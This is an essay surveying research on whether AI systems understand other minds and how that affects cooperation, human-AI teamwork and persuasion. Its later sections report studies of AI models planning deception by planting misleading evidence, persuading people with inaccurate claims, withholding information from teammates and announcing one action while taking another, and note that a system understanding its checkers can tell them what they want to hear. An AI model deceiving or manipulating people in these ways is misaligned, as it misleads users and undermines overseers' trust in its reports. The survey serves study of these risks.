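A state that uses AI to infer what people are thinking is a greater threat to its citizens than to rival governments. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to infer which of 100,000 claimants are dishonest. If 2% are dishonest and the system judges honest and dishonest claimants alike with 90% accuracy, it will correctly flag 1,800 people and wrongly flag 9,800, so about 84% of those flagged will be honest. Someone who missed an appointment because her child was ill may have to prove that she wants to work. The obvious way to make the system more accurate is to give it more information, such as claimants' messages, purchases and movements, which means watching everyone more closely.

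For many policies, the government can use aggregate data and doesn't need to know individuals' motives. To set a tax rate, it needs to know how much taxable income will fall, and it doesn't matter whether Alice works less because she resents the tax or because she wants to see her children. The planner in the redistribution game similarly treated players as interchangeable and kept no record of anyone's past, which the researchers present as an advantage for privacy. But a tax change could ruin a small group without changing total income, so someone has to look beyond the averages to find out.

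The government can also ask people for their views. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator. Each member of a small group writes down their opinion on a political question. The system drafts statements they might all accept, predicts how each member would rank them, and shows the group those likely to win the most support. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

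The Habermas Machine does have to infer what each person will accept. But it works from opinions that people have chosen to give it, and they can reject the result, so a wrong guess about someone does much less harm than it would in the benefits office.

Consultation has its own weaknesses. People who know their answers will shape a policy may exaggerate, and a majority can use a vote to exploit everyone else. When Karten and colleagues let three simulated workers elect who would set their taxes, two kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off.

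A government facing a single hostile rival can't use either of these alternatives. It has no population to average over, and if it asks the rival about its intentions, it has to work out whether the answer is a bluff.

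## Do today's language models understand others, and do they act on it?

When language models began to answer questions fluently, researchers gave them the theory of mind tests that psychologists had designed for people. Two papers from 2024, Kosinski's *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* and *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* by Strachan and colleagues, reported strong results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that some researchers saw theory of mind as a by-product of learning language on a large scale, and that others soon disputed this.

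Ullman found in 2023 that small changes to the stories made models fail. For example, if Anne moves the sandwich into a glass box, Sally can see it when she comes back, so she will look there, but a model that relies on the usual story will still answer "on the table". *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, a 2026 paper, varies the story more systematically. It combines nine beliefs, three desires and nine states of the world into 243 descriptions, and asks for each one which container a man called Jason would open. A model that understands how beliefs and desires lead to actions should give consistent answers across all 243.

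### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Someone who expects their opponent to play rock will play paper. Tests made for people check only the expectation and assume that the person will act on it. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that it is a mistake to assume this of language models, and they distinguish the ability to predict what others will do from the ability to act on that prediction.

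Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what another agent will do or think. In their experiments, they measure it by the share of a partner's moves that a model predicts correctly. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to a particular partner. They measure it by how much a model loses by not playing the best response:

regret = Σₜ (r\*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is what the model earned in round t, and r\*ₜ is what the best strategy against that partner would have earned. Neither definition requires a model to represent anyone's mind, so a program that only counts moves can do well on both.

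The researchers tested the two abilities by having models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A player who spots the pattern can earn almost 1 point a round, while one who chooses at random earns 0 on average. For comparison, they also tested a simple learner that kept a table of what had happened after each pair of moves.

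| Player | Moves predicted | Points lost per round against the best response | Points it would have lost by acting on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-based learner | 97% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 97% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 64% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama-2 predicted 92% of the moves but played little better than chance. In early experiments, similar models had chosen rock, paper and scissors about equally often. That is the safest strategy against an expert who could exploit any pattern, but a poor one against somebody who only plays rock. The DeepSeek model predicted badly but played almost perfectly.

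Even when Llama-3 70B was told what its opponent would do next, it still lost 0.24 points a round, three times as much as the learner that had to work this out. The best instructions the researchers found reduced the loss to 0.10.

In the prisoner's dilemma, regret is a strange measure of social ability. The best response to someone who always cooperates is to defect every time, so a model that cooperates in return counts as failing to adapt. Tit-for-tat is a better test, because defecting against it soon loses more points than it gains. The DeepSeek model predicted 89% of tit-for-tat's moves but scored 4.79 points a round less than the best response would have, which is worse than even a completely selfish player should do. The table-based learner fell short by 0.25 points a round.

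### Does the gap persist in newer models?

The models in those experiments are old. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer ones in a simulated house, where teams of agents had to move objects and open appliances. Each agent could enter only some of the rooms, knew things that the others didn't, and could send only a few messages. Suppose one agent knows which cabinet a bowl belongs in, but only its partner can reach that cabinet. The first agent has to realise that its partner doesn't know where the bowl belongs, and tell it in time. Bob kept track of the same sort of thing when Carol left the room.

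Completing the task counted as functional theory of mind. At the end, the researchers measured literal theory of mind by asking each agent what another agent knew, such as what state the other agent thought the fridge was in. The table shows average success over three attempts.

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard questions answered | Hard tasks completed | Hard questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
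| Gemini Pro | 39% | 28% | 7% | 63% |
| Gemini Flash | 43% | 28% | 4% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 18% | 3% | 44% |
| o3 | 13% | 34% | 5% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11% | 22% | 3% | 32% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6% | 5% | 6% | 44% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 3% | 0% | 8% | 37% |

The figures for the last three models are probably too low, because some of their runs were incomplete and the researchers counted the missing attempts as failures.

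On the hard tasks, every model was much better at identifying what its partners knew than at completing the task. Juneja and colleagues emphasise that no model completed any hard task in all three attempts, but even the best model succeeded only about one time in twelve, so three successes would have been surprising. The tasks were also hard by design, because the program that wrote them worked mainly from examples that recent models had failed.

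Results on the standard tasks are more mixed. Both Gemini models were better at completing tasks than at answering questions, and GPT-5.4 did equally well at both. Only o3 and GPT-5.4 mini were clearly better at answering.

Answering a question is also easier than completing a task with many steps. The researchers partly allowed for this by discarding any task that agents couldn't complete even when they all had full information. They also examined 40 failures by hand and traced 37 to agents mishandling who knew what. In one, an agent named the right cabinet only after its partners had used the wrong one and run out of messages. In eight, an agent did the physical work but never made sure that the teammate who needed to know had found out. I find these cases more convincing than the headline score.

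Other work has found similar gaps. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes SimpleToM, a test on which models are good at inferring what people know but much worse at predicting what those people will do as a result. For example, a model might recognise that a shopper doesn't know the milk in a sealed carton is sour, yet predict that she will complain instead of paying for it. The paper also reports that coding agents rarely ask what a user meant by a vague request and instead carry on with a confident guess.

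Models don't always have good literal theory of mind either. *ToMAS* (2026) cites results in which models scored above 80% on understanding a situation that required coordination, but below 40% on questions about what a partner knew. It also notes that agents sometimes fail to work together because of badly designed tools or protocols, which better theory of mind would not fix.

The gap therefore persisted in models from the first half of 2026, although it varied by model and task. Later models may do better.

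### Does more reasoning bring more cooperation?

Developers now train many models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Two studies from 2025 found that these reasoning models often cooperated less, even though they are better at mathematics and planning and so might be expected to recognize the benefits of cooperation more clearly.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models from four companies with and without reasoning. Each model played several games, 100 times each. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could give up 100 points so that the other gained 200. In the public goods game, each of four players could put 100 points into a pot, which was doubled and split equally among all four. A player who contributed therefore lost 50 points overall, while each of the others gained 50. In the dictator game, the model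 decided how much of its 100 points to give to a partner who had none.

| Model | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to the pot | Gave in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 96% | 50 points |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16% | 20% | 42 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 100% | 47 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3% | 2% | 30 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% | 49 points |
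| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 28 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 41 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 96% | 93% | 32 points |

Groups of four models also played the public goods game for ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less. GPT-4o then contributed less and less, so groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

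*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied a longer game with seven copies of the same model. Agents could join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other, or a group where they could not. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to its group's pot, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. Each agent would have earned 52 tokens a round if everyone had contributed everything, and 40 if nobody had contributed.

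Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as people in an earlier experiment. None of the four models without special reasoning training ever contributed five tokens or fewer. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed five or fewer 69% of the time, and averaged only 5.4. It earned 39.8 tokens a round, slightly less than it would have earned if every copy had contributed nothing and no copy had punished another.

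These studies mostly compared different models, which may differ in much more than reasoning. Comparisons within a single model gave mixed results. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o write out 15 steps of reasoning before choosing, its contributions to the pot fell from 96% to 33%. But switching on extended thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced its contributions only from 99% to 93%. In the other study, o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, from 9.3 tokens at the lowest to 11.1 at the middle and 12.6 at the highest, although the last figure comes from a single run.

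### Newer reasoning models

Later results cast doubt on a general link between reasoning and selfishness. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. The models performed similarly in coordination and strategic games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Reasoning made almost no difference to cooperation in two direct comparisons. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it.

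Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its size or reasoning ability did. The developer is still only a rough guide, since OpenAI's models cooperated between 1.5% and 54% of the time. The highest and lowest rates also come from different set-ups, because the largest models played only against fixed strategies while the smaller ones also played each other. But the difference in opponents doesn't explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, since it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its partner had cooperated.

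Claude Opus 4.6 played much like tit-for-tat, cooperating 93% of the time after a partner cooperated and 4.5% after a partner defected. Two players this strict would have trouble recovering from an accidental defection. With the payoffs in Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, generous tit-for-tat would cooperate after one defection in three.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest contrary result, that newer Claude and GPT models cooperated at least as much as older ones. Three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, played 20-round prisoner's dilemmas with a program that followed either a generous or an extortionate strategy. They cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. Overall, Claude 4.6 cooperated in 57% of rounds, the same as Claude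 3.5 had, and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 54%, compared with 43% for GPT-4o.

The newer models also understood the payoffs better. In the harmony game, cooperating earns a player more whatever the other does. Older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer ones always did. Some of the older models' choices in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore have come from confusion, so their cooperation isn't necessarily evidence of kindness.

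De Melo and colleagues caution that training data and safety training also changed between the two generations. The newer models still did better than the older ones in the harmony game when given less time to think, so longer thinking doesn't explain all of the improvement.

Reasoning can also support cooperation if the situation gives a model a reason to cooperate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), most of the nine models tested cooperated more when they learned that the other player was similar to them. With more reasoning effort, their choices came closer to those of the paper's formal model.

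### Understanding a partner and caring about one

A model can predict a partner, adapt to a partner, or choose as if the partner's payoff had value, and it can do one of these without the others. Llama-2 predicted its opponent without adapting, and the DeepSeek model adapted to a fixed opponent without predicting it well.

The dictator game comes closest to measuring concern for others by itself, because the partner makes no choices to predict or adapt to. All four reasoning versions gave less than their non-reasoning counterparts, which suggests that they put less weight on the partner's payoff. But they still gave between 28 and 42 points out of 100, while a purely selfish player would give nothing.

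It is harder to explain why o1 gave away 42 points in the dictator game but cooperated only 16% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, where its partner would have gained twice what o1 gave up. It may have favoured equal outcomes and expected its partner to keep its own points. Li and Shirado didn't ask the models what they expected, so their results can't show whether a model kept its points out of selfishness or because it expected its partner to do the same.

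How a player acts in the last round of a repeated game is also evidence of its concern for others, because a selfish player has no future cooperation left to protect. In the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, GPT-5.2 always defected against generous partners in the last round, while Claude 4.6 always cooperated with them. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, and otherwise only sometimes. All three models had understood the harmony game perfectly and cooperated about equally often overall.

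GPT-5.2 behaved as we would expect from a player that understands its partner and cares only about its own score. Claude's behaviour looks more like the Bayesian Reciprocator's, since it generally defected against extortionate partners. But Affonso, who saw a similar pattern in Claude models, points out that they may simply not apply the reasoning that defecting in the last round earns a higher score.

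A model told to look after its own interests is right to defect in a one-shot game, and doing so shows good understanding. A model that cooperated despite that instruction would have misunderstood either the game or the instruction. A low cooperation rate in a one-shot game is therefore no evidence of poor theory of mind.

However, neither of the 2025 studies told models to be selfish. Li and Shirado described the payoffs to the models and told them that everything else, including "preferable strategies", was uncertain. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave models no goal. The reasoning models that defected adopted a selfish aim without being given one. This matters to anyone who uses such a model without stating whose interests it should serve.

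The objection is also weaker in repeated games, where defecting can leave even a selfish player worse off. The DeepSeek model that did so badly against tit-for-tat was playing poorly even by selfish standards.

Language models can fail to cooperate even when they are told to help the group and lose nothing by helping. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested eight models in this situation, with instructions to maximize the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the agents' communication at a time, which separated agents that didn't know how to do the task from agents that could do it but didn't share what others needed. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it.

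These two problems needed different remedies. Explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked competence, while small rewards for sharing helped those that had been withholding information. *CoopEval* (2026) compares mechanisms for sustaining cooperation among language models. In all these experiments, the models' partners were programs or other models, so the results don't show how well the models would cooperate with people.

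## Does a machine that reads people better cooperate better with them?

People and machines can cooperate even when the machine isn't especially good at reading people. *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) reviews several experiments on this. In one from 2018, Crandall and colleagues had people play repeated games with an algorithm. Once the algorithm could send cheap signals, which are non-binding messages with no direct effect on payoffs, it cooperated with people about as well as people do with each other. Such signals help people understand the algorithm, which may matter as much as the algorithm understanding them.

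Machines can also cooperate badly because they have practised with the wrong partners. In the video game Overcooked, which researchers often use to study teamwork, two cooks prepare and serve dishes in a shared kitchen. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained with a model of how people play did better with people than agents trained with copies of themselves did.

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) explains why copies are poor training partners. Suppose Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and has to signal it to Bob by choosing a letter from A to D. If they train together, they may settle on A for 1, B for 2, C for 3 and D for 4. Another pair may do the same but swap B and C. Each pair communicates perfectly, but if Alice joins someone from the other pair, her new partner will misread every B and C.

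Carroll and colleagues' result shows that it helps to know how people play. It doesn't show that theory of mind helps, because a model built from records of people's moves only predicts behaviour. Ni and colleagues tested an agent that also estimates what its partner intends to do, such as fetch an onion. They sorted a large set of simulated partners into groups with similar habits and trained a specialist for each group. When the agent meets an unfamiliar partner, it uses its estimate to switch to the specialist that fits best. In Overcooked, it outperformed a single agent trained to work with everybody, and its lead grew with the number of training partners. However, the single agent had neither specialists nor a way of inferring intentions, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The unfamiliar partners were also programs, not people.

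### Switching theory of mind on and off

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim directly by giving 68 people the same AI partner with and without a theory of mind module. Each person made burgers to order in a game based on Overcooked, with an agent that ran on GPT-4o mini, a small language model. The module reviewed the game so far and wrote a note of up to 100 words about the person's habits, such as whether they dealt with the most urgent order first, and how the agent should adjust. Everyone played three games with the module on and three with it off, without knowing what the difference was. The table shows the average of people's best scores.

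| Who could send messages | Module off | Module on |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |

The module made no significant difference to the scores. Averaged over all 68 people, it lowered the best score by about 0.2 points, although the study was too small to rule out a gain of a few points. The module did raise the agent's share of the work by about two percentage points, and it made people feel that the agent understood them better.

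Perhaps the module wasn't very good. Zhang and colleagues had tested it beforehand with a rule-following program as the partner, and the average score was 136 with the module and 115.5 without it. They took this as proof that it worked, but they ran only ten games of each kind, and scores varied so much between games that the gap could easily be luck.

The game may also not have required theory of mind. The agent already had fixed rules for filling orders, and two cooks who can watch each other work in a shared kitchen rarely have false beliefs to correct. Gurney describes the same problem in a series of studies by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The AI helpers in those studies were supposed to reason about people's minds, but they could do the tasks without doing so, and perhaps do them better. Gurney recommends complex tasks in which the partners know different things, so that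 neither can do well without considering what the other knows.

People may also need time to learn how to work with a machine, and six short games leave little time for that. Earlier research found that teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports a new analysis suggesting that this conclusion was too pessimistic.

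Newer tests have used conversation instead of cooking. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, took GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B and applied four methods of improving theory of mind. Two used instructions, such as asking the model to take the user's perspective, and two used further training. All of them had raised the models' scores on tests with stories like Sally and Anne's. The researchers then measured how well the models helped simulated users:

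- On tasks with a definite goal, such as mathematics, coding and editing, no method produced a significant improvement. GPT-4o's best overall score on one set of questions rose from 83.2% to 83.4%, while every version of Llama did slightly worse than the original.
- In conversations about mental health, the best methods raised GPT-4o's overall rating from 7.37 to 7.58, which was statistically significant. Llama gained less, and further training lowered its ratings for ethical conduct.

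Gong and colleagues also asked 100 real people to discuss a personal problem with the models and rank the replies. People showed no significant preference for the improved versions of either model (*p* = 0.52 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for Llama). They may not have noticed such small differences, or they may have wanted different things from the conversation.

These null results count against the idea that giving a machine theory of mind will reliably make it a better partner. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) goes further, arguing that good collaboration requires people and machines to adapt to each other but doesn't require AI to have a theory of mind. However, a machine can hardly adapt to a person without some idea of what that person is likely to do. The experiments don't show whether it also needs some idea of the person's beliefs and wishes.

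### The person's theory of mind

There is better evidence that cooperation improves when people can read the machine. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, both alone and with a language model. Alone, they got 55.5% right. The paper estimates that working with GPT-4o raised this by 24 percentage points and working with Llama-3.1-8B by 16, although Llama alone got only 39% right. People also improved on questions that the AI could not answer alone, so they were doing more than copying its answers.

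The people who did best alone did not always do best with AI. To find out why, Riedl and Weidmann had language models score each person's messages for signs of theory of mind, such as taking into account what information the AI had or lacked. The table shows, in log-odds, how strongly these scores predicted correct answers. Zero means no relationship.

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People working alone | 0.40 | −0.16 to 0.99 |
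| Additional effect when working with AI | 0.65 | 0.02 to 1.26 |

Theory of mind therefore seems to matter more when people work with AI, but the interval for the additional effect only just excludes zero. The AI's replies also tended to be slightly better when someone showed more signs of theory of mind than they usually did. This result is more persuasive because a fixed trait, such as intelligence or experience with chatbots, cannot explain it.

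Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that they can't show cause and effect. They measured theory of mind from the messages themselves, and a clear message may get a good reply whether or not its writer was thinking about what the AI knew. They suggest training AI to respond to what users know and need, instead of only making it more accurate. Gong and colleagues' results suggest that better scores on story-based tests won't be enough to achieve this.

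### When people don't reciprocate

A machine can be good at its own job and still make a team perform worse. In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) added automated players to teams in a Nintendo game. Team performance fell, even though the AI was better at the task than people were. According to Atella-Suri and Kube's review, teams with an automated player had more coordination failures, and people trusted their teams less and put in less effort.

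Karpus and colleagues found in 2021 that, in social dilemmas, people exploit cooperative machines more readily than they exploit cooperative people. In a larger experiment with 3,552 participants, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues found that people were less fair, less trusting and less cooperative when AI made the other player's decisions (*Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, 2024).

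The possibility that others are using AI can reduce cooperation, even if a person makes the final decision. Atella-Suri and Kube had groups of four play a public goods game. Each person had 20 tokens, and every token they put into the pot returned 0.4 to each of the four. None of the 161 people in the main comparison could use AI. Half knew that nobody else in their group could either, and they contributed 9.53 tokens on average. The other half knew that some of the others might, and they contributed 7.39, or 22% less. The evidence is not very strong, since a one-sided test gave *p* = 0.042. But people also put in 18% less effort in a second game where, unlike in the first, they did best by matching the others.

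Their estimates of what the others would put in the pot fell only from 7.79 tokens to 7.28, which could be chance. The contribution they thought others would consider appropriate fell more clearly, from 8.64 to 6.61, and they felt less close to group members who might be using AI. Those who expected selfish advice had some reason to. When the researchers asked two chatbots what to do in this game, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing 95 times out of 100. Gemini 3 Fast did so 43 times and recommended contributing everything 54 times.

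Not every study finds that people treat machines differently. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) found that cooperation in groups of people and AI depended on how members behaved, not on whether they were labelled as AI. This fits ordinary public goods games, where most people contribute more when others do. Differences between the games may explain the conflicting results. A label matters most in a single round, when people have no other information, and Atella-Suri and Kube's participants played each game only once.

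How much a machine can achieve by understanding a person who won't cooperate depends on the person's reason. If Alice refuses because she wrongly expects the machine to be selfish, it can correct her belief with a gift or a message. If she knows that the machine is cooperative and takes advantage of it, she has no false belief for it to correct.

Suppose Alice is kind to people but exploits machines. A machine that has information only about how she treats people might trust her as much as Bob trusted his established partner, and stop giving only after her second refusal. This would limit its losses to two gifts, but neither would gain anything from then on. A machine that recognised that Alice's reputation among people was a poor guide to how she treats machines would stop sooner, but it still could not make her cooperate.

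Machines may be able to get people to reciprocate more by giving them a selfish reason to, such as the prospect of losing future gifts. People who drove cars that swerved automatically had no such reason, and they stopped taking turns. It also matters who loses out when a machine is too generous. An assistant that does all the work for its user is doing its job, but a delivery robot that gives way to everyone delays the people waiting for their parcels.

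A machine that understood how people react to AI could also get more cooperation in a less honest way, by hiding what it is. Atella-Suri and Kube describe an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which bots got more cooperation from people than other people did, but lost this advantage when participants learned they were playing with a bot. In Dvorak and colleagues' games, people also behaved worse when they knew that AI was deciding, but not when they were unsure.

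### Persuasion and deception

Knowing what someone believes is as useful for deceiving them as for helping them. A swindler could use the Bayesian Reciprocator's records of who saw what to choose victims. If Carol left the room before Bob cheated Alice, Bob can work out that Carol will still trust him.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether language models can plan a series of actions that will lead other agents to believe something, without talking to them. For example, an agent might frame another for its own misconduct by leaving misleading evidence in plain sight and hiding the rest. The best current models could plan for what others would believe, but succeeded more often when the plan did not involve deception. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025), a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, said that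 AI systems are already better than people at deception in conversation.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with expert persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, and how much further the AI moved it.

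| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In another experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After four and a half months, its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable.

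Little of the AI's advantage seems to come from reading the individual. The researchers told it to persuade by providing information, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they limited it to messages as short and slow as the debaters', about 50 words every minute and a half, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours studying how it argued. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. People who relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

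The AI may still have chosen claims to suit each person, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test a version that couldn't do this. But if it had understood people much better than the debaters did, it should have kept some of its lead when it wrote at their length and speed.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, designed a game to separate persuasion from mind-reading. A persuader tried to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts about the proposals and withholding others. Which facts would persuade the target depended on what the target already knew and cared about. Some persuaders could see this information, while others had to find it out by asking.

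The first target was a program that responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did very well when it could see what the program knew and valued, but no better than chance when it had to find out. Human persuaders did moderately well in both cases. With people as targets, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, although the difference was significant only when o3 could see what the target knew and valued. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people by other means, such as rhetoric, without working out what they know and value.

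Since o3 dates from 2025, newer models may be better at asking the right questions. Even o3's weakness offers limited protection, because a company with detailed records of its users could give a model the information it failed to discover.

### Ability and aims

A defender of machine theory of mind can reply that the danger comes from what a system is trying to do. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, for example, ChatGPT-4o was one of the persuaders and also held the unrelated chats used for comparison. It had the same abilities in both roles and differed only in its instructions.

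This is a good reply to the claim that theory of mind is harmful in itself. But it also shows how easily the aim can change, since whoever writes the instructions can turn a helpful system into a persuader. A system's aims are harder to check than its abilities. Payne's simulated leaders, for example, announced one action and then deliberately took another. A system that understands the people checking it can also more easily tell them what they want to hear.

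A good cause doesn't guarantee honest methods either. If an AI raising money for children is rewarded only for donations, its reward doesn't depend on whether its claims are true. In the policy conversations, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

Keeping theory of mind out of machines would probably have done little to prevent this, because the AI persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The case for restricting what a machine can infer is stronger when it has private information about someone, or when a company profits from that person's attachment to it. Gausen describes long-term studies in which people sought more and more AI companionship while enjoying it less. The module that Zhang and colleagues tested made people feel better understood without improving their scores,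 and a company that earns money from every hour of conversation might welcome that result.

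## Can AI systems cooperate with each other by other means?

AI systems that deal only with each other have options that people lack. They can practise together for millions of rounds, read each other's code and run as copies of the same program. They can also hand their decisions to a mediator or sign contracts that software enforces. Cooperation without a human-like theory of mind should therefore be most likely to work between such systems.

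Even well-designed AI systems will need some way to cooperate. In an example from *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), two AI agents each provide half of a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as its worse half. Both agents care mostly about the quality of the whole service, as their designers wanted. An agent's score is that quality, plus 4 if its own half is the worse one, or plus 2 if the halves are equal. If both choose 7, they score 9 each. But an agent that drops to 6 scores 10, so the other drops to 5, and so on until both choose 0. The service is then worthless, and each agent scores 2.

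### Learning to adapt

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small neural networks on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. A player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the other player 2. The networks learned to maximize their own payoffs and had no built-in model of anyone's beliefs or wishes. They played half their games against another learning network and half against fixed strategies, each with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating on the first move and after each possible outcome of the previous round. The networks had to work out from the moves alone who they were playing.

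The learning networks came to cooperate with each other. They learned to defect instead when the researchers told each network what kind of opponent it had, including the exact probabilities of any fixed strategy, or when the networks trained only against other learners.

It is odd that telling players more about their opponents should ruin cooperation. To explain it, Weis and colleagues reproduced the process in stages:

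1. They trained a network only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its opponent's strategy during a game and switch to the best response.
2. They froze that network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to make cooperation just attractive enough that the first kept cooperating, while it took the larger share itself. This is the kind of extortion that Press and Dyson described.
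3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each rewarded the other for cooperating and adapted to the other's rewards, so both cooperated more.

Bob was in a similar position against Extort2, where he earned the most by always giving. If Alice is also adapting to pressure from Bob, she ends up giving too.

Rewarding a player for cooperating only works if that player adapts during the game. A network that knows its opponent from the start can settle on a response in advance, and one that has met only other learners has had little reason to learn to adapt. Rewarding either network doesn't change how it plays, so its opponent might as well defect.

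The networks still have to infer their opponent's strategy, but this is behaviour prediction. In one of the two training methods, the network explicitly learned to predict the next moves and payoffs, then simulated 15 rounds ahead before choosing a move. It might have developed something like a concept of intent, but the training didn't require one.

Learning this way takes a lot of practice. That method used about 800,000 games, or 80 million rounds, to master one game with two options. The other method was less stable. Some of its pairs of extortioners began to cooperate but then went back to defecting.

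The networks would also be bad partners for people who always cooperate, since such people would give them no incentive to cooperate in return. Partway through training, the networks mostly defected once they had identified an opponent whose strategy didn't resemble tit-for-tat.

### Reading each other's code

Programs can also cooperate in a game they play only once, if they can read each other first. In an open-source game, each player submits a program, and each program sees the other's code before it chooses a move. Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example that fits on two lines:

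```
If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate.
Otherwise, defect.
```

Suppose Alice and Bob both submit this program in the gift game. The programs match, so both give, and Alice and Bob get 2 each. If Alice instead submits a program that always keeps, Bob's program detects the difference and keeps too, and she gets 0. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, which makes this a program equilibrium. Comparing the two programs' text is enough, so neither program needs to infer anything.

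But one extra space in Alice's copy would make both programs defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a case where the code would naturally differ. Two charitable funds have $10,000 each. Both value a dollar spent on climate change at 2, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning up its own town at 3. Each fund values the result at 40,000 if both spend their money on the climate, but at only 30,000 if both clean up their own towns. Yet whatever one fund does, the other does better by cleaning up its own town. Each fund's software probably contains code about its own town, so the two programs would never match.

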